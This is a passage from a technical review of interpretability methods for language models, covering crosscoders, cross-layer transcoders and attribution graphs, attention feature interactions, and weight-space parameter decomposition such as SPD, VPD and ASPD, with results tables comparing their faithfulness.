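A feature written into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so the SAE at each layer where it is present needs its own latent for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which two features last for five layers and MLPs combine them into a third, which is present for the last three of those layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer need 13 latents to represent these features, while one dictionary for all five layers could represent them with three.

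Neighboring layers can also compute a feature together. Suppose a feature adds the vector (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream, with one MLP adding (0.6, 0) and the next adding (0, 0.8). If each MLP has its own transcoder, each transcoder is trained on only one part of the feature. With a training penalty of 0.3 for each active latent, both transcoders learn their parts, and the feature appears as two weak latents. These latents are at right angles to each other, so comparing their directions does not show that they are parts of the same feature.

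If the penalty for each active latent is 0.7, neither transcoder represents the feature, because a latent would reduce the squared error by only 0.36 in the first and 0.64 in the second. A single latent that wrote to both layers would incur the penalty once and reduce the total error by 1.0. Lindsey and colleagues call this spreading of a feature over several layers cross-layer superposition, and think it is natural in a network with more layers than a computation has steps.

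### The argument that activations are the wrong evidence

A more general objection applies to any dictionary trained on one layer's activations. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which give the most compact description of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of the network's whole computation. Dictionary learning searches for features of the activations, and Bushnaq and Chughtai give four reasons it may not find features of the model.

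Activations are transformed data, so they contain patterns from the data that the network never uses. If every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve but the network treats x and y as unrelated, a dictionary will still use latents to represent the curve. The describable latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks seem to be a real example of this.

The network may also use a pattern that an SAE finds but divide it differently. An SAE might cut a curve into 500 pieces according to where the data lie, while the network uses 100 directions, with the finest resolution where later layers need it.

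Sparsity also does not show whether the network treats "blue square" as one feature or two. A sparse dictionary may merge the color and the shape into one feature, as in feature composition, while later layers use them separately.

Their last reason is that computation leaves by-products in the activations. Ten neurons can approximate x² for a single input x, and the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation. Nothing in the activation distinguishes that direction from the others. In a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, these ten-dimensional spaces overlap. A dictionary could return many directions that seem related to the right tasks but that no later layer reads.

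Bushnaq and Chughtai conclude that before researchers choose features, they need information about how the network uses its activations. This information could come from other layers, from gradients (which measure how sensitive later results are to each activation) or from the weights.

In the discussion below their essay, one commenter suggested that researchers can change a latent and see whether the output changes as expected. Bushnaq and Chughtai accepted that this shows whether a direction matters, but a direction close to the true one would also pass. Another commenter argued that a dictionary is valuable if people can read it, even if the network divides the same concepts differently. Bushnaq and Chughtai answered that this would equally justify using the raw neurons, which reconstruct everything perfectly. Their answer is strongest when the goal is to trace a computation, because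 detecting whether a concept is present doesn't require dividing concepts as the network does.

Bushnaq and Chughtai acknowledge that their argument is not a proof, and nobody has measured how often their examples occur in language models. They concede that using several layers is not enough. If an MLP only rotates a curve that the network doesn't use, a transcoder trained on that MLP will still cut the curve into pieces.

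### How long features last

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of persistence in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained one SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example, and expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, latents fired at many layers, and the variance in layer for a typical latent was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together. But on any one token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 percent of the latent's own total. A latent usually fired at one layer on a given token, and the layer varied between tokens.

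One reason is that a feature's direction changes from layer to layer. If it turned by 30 degrees at each layer, its cosine similarity to a fixed latent would be 0.87 after one layer, 0.5 after two and 0 after three. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. With this correction, each latent's activity on a single token spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

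A crosscoder allows for changing directions. It reads several layers at once, computes a single set of latents f, and gives each latent a separate decoder direction for every layer:

```
f    = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l x^l + b_enc)
x̂^l  = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l
loss = Σ_l ‖x^l − x̂^l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖W_dec,i^l‖
```

Here x^l is the activation at layer l, and the penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. Lawson's SAE matches features across layers by their direction, while a crosscoder matches them by the inputs on which they are active.

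Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which indicates that the separate SAEs had learned many duplicate latents. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Most of its latents were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions also drifted across layers, even where the latents remained strong.

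The gradual fading fits cross-layer superposition, but it could also occur if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues said that distinguishing the two explanations would require analyzing the computation itself. A crosscoder that reads all layers is unsuited to that analysis because its latents depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so they cannot represent causes.

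### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, x^l, and helps predict the MLP outputs, y, of that layer and all later ones:

```
f^l  = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)
ŷ^l  = W_dec^(1→l) f^1 + … + W_dec^(l→l) f^l
loss = Σ_l ‖y^l − ŷ^l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^l‖ f_i^l)
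```

In the penalty, W_dec,i^l is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Tanh rises and then levels off near 1, so the penalty roughly counts active latents. The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers then built a replacement model, which runs the original network with its usual attention but substitutes ŷ for every MLP's output. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Barez and colleagues point out that an 18-layer model is relatively small.

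To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues used a more constrained version, the local replacement model. It adds back the reconstruction error at every layer and token, and it freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

Freezing makes the effect of one latent on another linear, equal to the first latent's strength times a fixed weight. All such effects on the second latent add up to its input before its threshold. An attribution graph shows the strongest effects, running from the prompt to the output.

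These graphs have shorter paths than those from per-layer transcoders. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT reduced this chain to latents in layer 1. On one prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 without it.

The error corrections enter the graph as nodes that affect others but have no inputs of their own. In one representative graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens with a CLT, compared with 37 percent with per-layer transcoders. In both cases, the rest began at error nodes. For a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not explain why the model refused.

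Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can affect the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, known names suppress "can't answer" latents, and a graph does not show this unless researchers add those latents by hand.

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs without using the same mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed more after further layers, and far more in size than in direction. Larger cross-layer transcoders matched the original model slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size, so scale alone seems unlikely to fix the mismatch.

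### A step that the dictionary can skip

The main objection to CLTs concerns computations with an intermediate step. Suppose an input u causes layer 1 to compute a, and layer 2 then computes b from a. A sparse CLT can let one latent in layer 1 write both results:

```
network:      u → a → b

sparse CLT:   u → a
              u → b
```

Two separate latents and the shortcut both give a perfect reconstruction. If every strength and decoder length is 1, a penalty proportional to length is 2 for the separate latents but only √2 (about 1.41) for the shortcut, because its two decoder vectors are concatenated. The tanh makes the shortcut's relative penalty even smaller. If someone removes a, however, the network loses b but the CLT still predicts it.

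*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network with two pairs of yes-or-no inputs. The first layer detects whether the inputs within each pair differ, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether this is true of both pairs. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer, while per-layer transcoders found the second step. Eight of the CLT's first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, and four of these each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes.

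Similar signs appear in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across layers.

The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software license, where "sell" follows a list of verbs. Per-layer transcoders found latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar change worked on an invented license. The CLT graph had no such latents and suggested that the model had memorized the text. Nobody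 knows the true computation, and the researchers concede that the CLT could be right and the intermediate latents an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Commenters said the test on the small network should include inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but argued that two procedures can give the same answer on every input and still take different steps, as different ways of multiplying do. Commenters also objected that the license case might show only that this CLT had missed one latent. The researchers replied that the loss encourages this kind of omission.

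They proposed penalizing each decoder vector separately, which would raise the shortcut's penalty from 1.41 to 2. But a commenter who had tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed over layers. That would make sense if the incentive comes mostly from the penalty on the number of active latents, since the shortcut still uses one where the faithful account uses two. Another proposal lets latents write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not the shortcut in the two-layer example.

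The strongest defense of CLT graphs is that researchers check them against the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a case in which a model has to use Texas as an intermediate step to name a state capital. After researchers altered the Texas latents, the original model answered "Sacramento". The paper argues that matching outputs cannot show that a CLT's parts correspond to the network's, but that predictions about interventions on the original network remain partly independent of the CLT.

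The usual intervention can still miss a skipped step. Ablating everything the shortcut latent writes removes both a and b, as the faulty graph predicts. To detect the error, researchers would have to remove a alone and check whether b remains.

### Unfaithful transcoders within a single layer

Returning to per-layer transcoders would not guarantee faithfulness either. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. The transcoders recovered the correct latents until he repeated one data point often enough to make up 5 percent of the data. That point had 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. Although the layer processes it like any other point, the transcoder learned a latent specific to it, because activating one latent is sparser than activating the three correct ones.

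Olah largely removed this latent by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Some of the remaining latents were slightly rotated. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where superposition would add irrelevant entries to the Jacobian.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied the same measure to six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, their alignment with the MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from latents that closely resembled single neurons.

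Which kind of transcoder works better may also depend on the network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved similarly in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late MLPs, and both did much worse when they replaced every MLP on all tokens.

### Attention spread over heads

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head determines which positions to copy information from and what to copy. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. CLT graphs freeze these weights, so they show what a head moved but not why it attended to particular positions.

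In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" next. The original attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came right after "Aunt". Likewise, when the model chose option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer to the letter B without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

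A dictionary for a single head may not help, because several heads can perform one function together. Suppose one head puts half its attention on "Sally" and half on "visiting", while another puts half on "Sally" and half on "sad". Together they favor "Sally" two to one over either other word, though neither head's pattern shows that preference. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

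Heads also act in sequence. At each layer, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, so there are 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion, possible routes across ten layers. The effect of one CLT latent on a distant one is a sum over all these routes.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed both problems. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that an effect between neighboring layers passes through at most one head. They then wrote the activation at the query position as a sum of latents, with strengths f and directions d, and the activation at the key position as a sum with strengths g and directions e. Multiplying out gives a head's score before the softmax:

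```
score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W e_j) + terms for bias and error
```

The matrix W is specific to the head. With 100 active latents at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of latents to consider for each head, so the method lists only the largest.

In the Aunt Sally text, one important pair had a latent for names of aunts and uncles at each position. When the researchers removed this latent from the keys of the most relevant heads, the model predicted other common aunt names. They had to edit about 3 to 10 percent of all the model's heads to get this result. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention, probably because unedited heads otherwise compensate.

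This method loses some of the advantages of CLTs, because residual-stream SAEs again require a separate dictionary for each layer, and effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries that replace or describe attention layers, but the errors accumulated over layers until they dominated the graphs. The softmax also makes positions compete, so explaining why a head attended to one position can require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

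Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the user first stated a harmful purpose. Latents for the correct answer still usually identified the right option. However, a refusal latent in the query interacted with latents for harmful phrases in the keys and reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal latent restored accuracy to 93 percent, which is strong evidence that it contributes to the behavior. The refusal latent also interacted with parts of the activation that the dictionary had not reconstructed, in ways the researchers could not explain.

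Other work studies attention without a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces that determine a head's scores and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained. Parameter decomposition can split the attention matrices directly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool with which Anthropic has returned to studying single heads. However, a head that shares a function with others may be as hard to interpret alone as a polysemantic neuron.

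## Decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations

Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so some researchers look there for its mechanisms, the separate steps it can carry out. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) summarize the argument that weights are the natural place to look if gradient descent writes mechanisms into them. Weights could also show which patterns a network actually uses, information that Bushnaq and Chughtai found missing from activations.

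A weight matrix can be split into parts that add up to it. If W = P₁ + P₂, the layer's output is the sum of what P₁ and P₂ produce, and on many inputs one of them contributes nothing. P₁ might respond only to a direction that the current activation lacks, or it might feed a neuron that the ReLU then sets to zero. Parameter decomposition looks for a split in which few parts matter on any one input.

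The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dates from early 2025. It stored each part as a full copy of the network's weights, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts each input would use, and APD estimated each part's importance from gradients, which can be misleading. That June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that replaces the full copies with small pieces of single matrices and removes pieces at random to find which ones an input depends on. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that APD could barely handle.

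In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then added removals chosen to do as much damage as possible, and they call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They used it to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model, which no earlier version of the method had done.

### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

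VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum and then tests altered versions of it:

```
W   = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ
W′  = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ
m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c        (r_c lies between 0 and 1)
```

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with its read direction, v_c, and outputs its write direction, u_c, scaled by the result. W may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the first line always holds exactly.

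g_c is the subcomponent's causal importance on the current token. An importance of 1 means the network's output would change without the subcomponent, and 0 means removing all or part of it has no effect. Measuring importance directly for thousands of subcomponents on every token would take far too long, so a second network learns to predict it from activations throughout the model. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model they studied.

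The mask m_c scales the subcomponent by a factor that can lie anywhere between its importance g_c and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, one with importance 0.3 can shrink to 30 percent, and one with importance 0 can be removed entirely. The remainder always has importance 0.

During training, the language model runs with the altered matrices W′, and the loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far its predictions move from the original ones. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. Training uses both stochastic ablation, which draws the values r_c at random, and adversarial ablation, which adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible. Random draws alone can miss rare combinations of values that greatly change the predictions. When the researchers trained without adversarial ablation, they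 could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

The full loss has five terms:

```
loss = β₁ · divergence under adversarial masks
     + β₂ · divergence under random masks
     + β₃ · Σ_c g_c^p
     + β₄ · Σ_c g_c^p log₂(1 + F_c)
     + β₅ · ‖Δ‖²
```

The first two terms keep the predictions right, the third keeps the number of important subcomponents small, and the last shrinks the remainder. In the fourth, F_c is the sum of g_c^p over a batch of text, roughly the number of tokens on which subcomponent c matters. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so F_c gets closer to a count of those tokens.

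The fourth term penalizes merging two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. If both write in the direction u but read different directions, u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Suppose each mechanism matters on 4 tokens in a batch, with no overlap. The third term is 8 whether or not they merge. The fourth is 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4, for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6, for the separate ones, so training favors keeping them separate.

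### Removing unused parts in any combination

A less demanding test would remove all the unimportant parts at once and check the output, but it could accept an incorrect decomposition. Suppose a matrix consists of the single number 1, so its output equals its input, and the network uses it the same way on English and French text. The correct decomposition has one part with weight 1. A decomposition that splits by language has part A with weight 1 for English and part B with weight 1 for French. Because the weights must add up to 1, it also has a remainder of −1. On an English token, only A has importance 1.

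| Left in place on an English token | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and the remainder | 0 |
| A, B and the remainder | 1 |

Removing both unimportant parts or neither gives the correct output of 1, but removing only one gives the wrong output. Random and adversarial masks include these cases, so VPD penalizes the split. Ordinary SAE training has no such check, so a latent that absorbs part of another has to be right only when the inactive latents are exactly zero.

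Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which every training text has its own component that reproduces the network's output on that text alone. This lookup table would match the network perfectly on the training data without explaining how the network works. It fails the stricter test because the components for other texts interfere when left in place.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the English token and another for the French one, the two sets together should work on both. In the example, the combined sets give an output of 2. Under the requirement, parts that cancel each other both count as important. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does.

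### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were alive at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On a typical token, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero.

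The model's loss, and the training compute to which that loss corresponds, depended on how much of the decomposition remained in place.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

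The subcomponents together almost equal the original model, but the few that VPD marks as important on each token perform only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE gave a similar result. VPD replaces every layer, which is harder, but it was tested on a far smaller model. The researchers also caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute equally efficiently.

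The evidence on splitting is more encouraging. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. In all four runs, including the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents fired at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy were about the same. (The figure of 9,972 uses a looser definition of "alive".) One would expect a steady count if the weights contain a limited number of mechanisms. The count also stayed steady in every other model the team decomposed with SPD or VPD, all of them small. In transcoders for the same model as in the four runs, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

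A second test was a direct search for the pieces of a split. In the transcoder with 4,000 latents per layer, 57 percent of latents had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the version with 32,000. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because if two runs find rather different directions, few subcomponents will have two matches, whether or not any of them split.

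### Comparison with transcoders

At equal sparsity, replacing all four MLP layers with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did, and this held for three ways of counting sparsity. But the test favored VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output.

They therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions, and the clear advantage disappeared. The results now depended on whether each transcoder read the original model's activations, which Bushnaq and colleagues call clean input, or activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements.

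| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested with the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Best per-layer transcoder trained on clean input | 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Best per-layer transcoder trained on input with errors | 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The figures for the other input cover all the transcoders trained in that way. A transcoder that copied what its MLP does should perform about equally well on either input. These transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, so their good scores overstate how faithful they are. VPD performed well in both settings, but its random masks had exposed it to a wide range of altered activations during training. Each transcoder was trained on only one kind of input, and training on a mixture might make transcoders more robust too.

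In an interpretability test, a language model had to spot which of several texts did not belong. VPD subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder latents, as long as the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Attention across several heads

Activation dictionaries have struggled with attention because several heads can share one function. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of a whole attention layer at once, so a subcomponent can extend over all its heads, and most of them do. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

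```
score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_cᵀ x) (u_cᵀ R u_c′) (v_c′ᵀ y)
```

Here x is the activation at the attending token and y is the activation at the earlier one. The index c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents, and R accounts for the distance between the tokens. Each head uses its own section of the u vectors. In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were alive, so there are 720 pairs, far fewer than activation latents can form.

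One pair of query and key subcomponents in this layer makes heads attend to the previous token and others just before it. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Researchers had traditionally attributed this behavior to a single "previous token head". The same query subcomponent also combines with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and this pair makes different heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text at different distances.

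In a third case, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". Together they pick out constructions such as "there is" and "it seems", though rather crudely, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers could not tell whether the model is too small to detect these constructions more precisely or whether a later layer does this better.

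These results are among VPD's most useful, but not all of its subcomponents are sparse. The two behind attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, and the vast majority of attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one subcomponent that is almost always on. These subcomponents resemble the dense latents of SAEs.

### How well the removal test holds up

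VPD's claim to faithfulness rests on the test that unimportant parts are removable in any combination, and the published decomposition passes it only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversarial search more steps than it had in training and measured the divergence from the original model:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
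| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With enough searching, one can therefore find supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal makes the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing.

Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, though. In a network with superposition, every unused mechanism adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Most of these contributions cancel, so the total is typically about 1. If an adversary removes only the negative ones, the total becomes about 5,000 × 0.01, or 50, even though no mechanism is wrong. To limit this effect, the researchers made the adversary use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, so quirks of a single text cannot explain the whole failure. They suggest requiring robustness only against removals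 that someone studying or editing a model would plausibly make, and they believe much more robustness is achievable.

The method also lacks a principled measure of simplicity, which it needs to rule out counting the whole network as a single valid component. VPD limits subcomponents to rank one and penalizes frequent use, but Bushnaq and colleagues regard both as stand-ins for their goal of a short description of the network's computation. The researchers have not yet explained how subcomponents interact inside the neurons' nonlinear functions, so even a perfect list of subcomponents would leave part of the computation unexplained.

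### Agreement between runs

If a network's mechanisms are definite parts of its weights, separate decompositions should find the same parts. An appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares runs that differ only in their random start, using the average cosine similarity between the closest-matching parts.

| Decomposition | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
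| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

VPD's agreement is well above chance but far below that of standard transcoders. It averaged only 0.28 for whole subcomponents, with read and write directions taken together. Part of the gap probably comes from the training objective, since transcoders trained on final predictions agreed even less than VPD. Many internal arrangements can produce the same predictions, but fewer can reproduce each layer's output.

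### Decomposing only the part that matters

Training time is another obstacle, since even the four-layer model required a long run. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, decomposes only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

Running parameter decomposition on those inputs alone doesn't work, because activations from a narrow set of texts fill only a small part of activation space. A subcomponent can do anything in the directions they never reach, so removing it would have unpredictable effects on other texts. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text at the same time. On ordinary text the remainder stays fully in place, so the method doesn't have to explain it. On the chosen inputs, adversarial ablation can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents have to produce the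 right output by themselves.

They tried this on code in CSS, the language for styling web pages. Decomposing the same four-layer model this way took about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more in every other language they tested.

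Their most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these lines erased both completions and changed the model's predictions on other text by less than 0.01. The researchers then swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one from each line. The model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. Training never rewards success at such a swap, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss. They tried the swap on only two pairs of subcomponents, and it worked on both. However, short memorized phrases are easy to edit, and general knowledge may be much harder.

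### Using activations to choose among weight decompositions

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, start from the premise that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not show which one the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), lets activation features decide. It trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and gives every latent its own rank-one weight component, which is switched on exactly when the latent is active:

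```
loss = ‖W x − Σ_c s_c u_c (v_cᵀ x)‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²
```

In the first term, x is the input to the matrix W, and s_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. In the second, r is the residual-stream activation and r̂ is its reconstruction from the latents. The first term trains the components on the output of W, so the method doesn't have to learn from changes in predictions many layers later.

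ASPD works on much larger models than VPD's original test. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported results for one matrix in each of three models, including an attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. A language model tried to spot the odd one out among five texts, where guessing scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
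| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In the two larger models, VPD's components were no more recognizable than chance. When Cao and colleagues made adjustments to help VPD, such as ignoring low importance values, its results improved on GPT-2 but stayed near chance on the larger models. However, Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD usually needs careful tuning for each new model, and Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty weight for all three. The comparison shows that VPD does not transfer easily to large models, though it does not show that transfer is impossible.

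ASPD also supports edits. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random components did. For VPD the ratio was 0.9. The researchers then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small and recovered components for a well-studied task, in which the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and has to answer "Mary".

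However, ASPD drops two of VPD's central requirements. Its components need not add up to the original weights, and the inactive ones need not be removable in every combination. When Cao and colleagues added versions of these requirements to the transcoder, its scores mostly fell. They acknowledge that the removal requirement prevents feature splitting by design, and leave its use in ASPD for later work. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD. By that standard, decomposing weights differs little from decomposing activations, and ASPD may inherit the splitting and absorption of the sparse dictionary that controls it.

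### Whether weights make the answer unique

Decomposing weights rules out many wrong answers. An SAE can keep adding latents as long as the data vary, while the parts of a matrix must sum to that matrix without interfering with one another. This is probably why VPD's count of live subcomponents levels off. The subcomponents themselves are not stable, though, and equally good decompositions can differ for several reasons.

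One is the rotation problem familiar from ICA. A matrix that leaves every vector in a plane unchanged can be split into one part for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical, or equally well into one part for each diagonal. If both parts are important on every token, no removal test can distinguish the two splits. Only the plane is uniquely determined, so researchers should compare groups of subcomponents. VPD includes a step to group subcomponents that tend to be important together, but the groups from different runs had an average similarity of only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues had done little to tune this step.

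Redundancy is another reason. If either of two mechanisms can do the same job alone, the penalty on importance favors keeping one and calling the other unimportant, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that copies a number in two separate attention layers, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition.

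What counts as one mechanism can also depend on VPD's penalties. Suppose English and French activations lie along perpendicular directions e and f, and the network reads both through the single direction e + f. The parts u eᵀ and u fᵀ add up exactly to u(e + f)ᵀ, and removing either part has no effect on the other language, so this split passes the test that the earlier example failed. The number of important parts per token is the same with or without the split, so the penalty on frequent use determines the outcome and favors two parts. Someone who thinks the network has one general mechanism would call this feature splitting.

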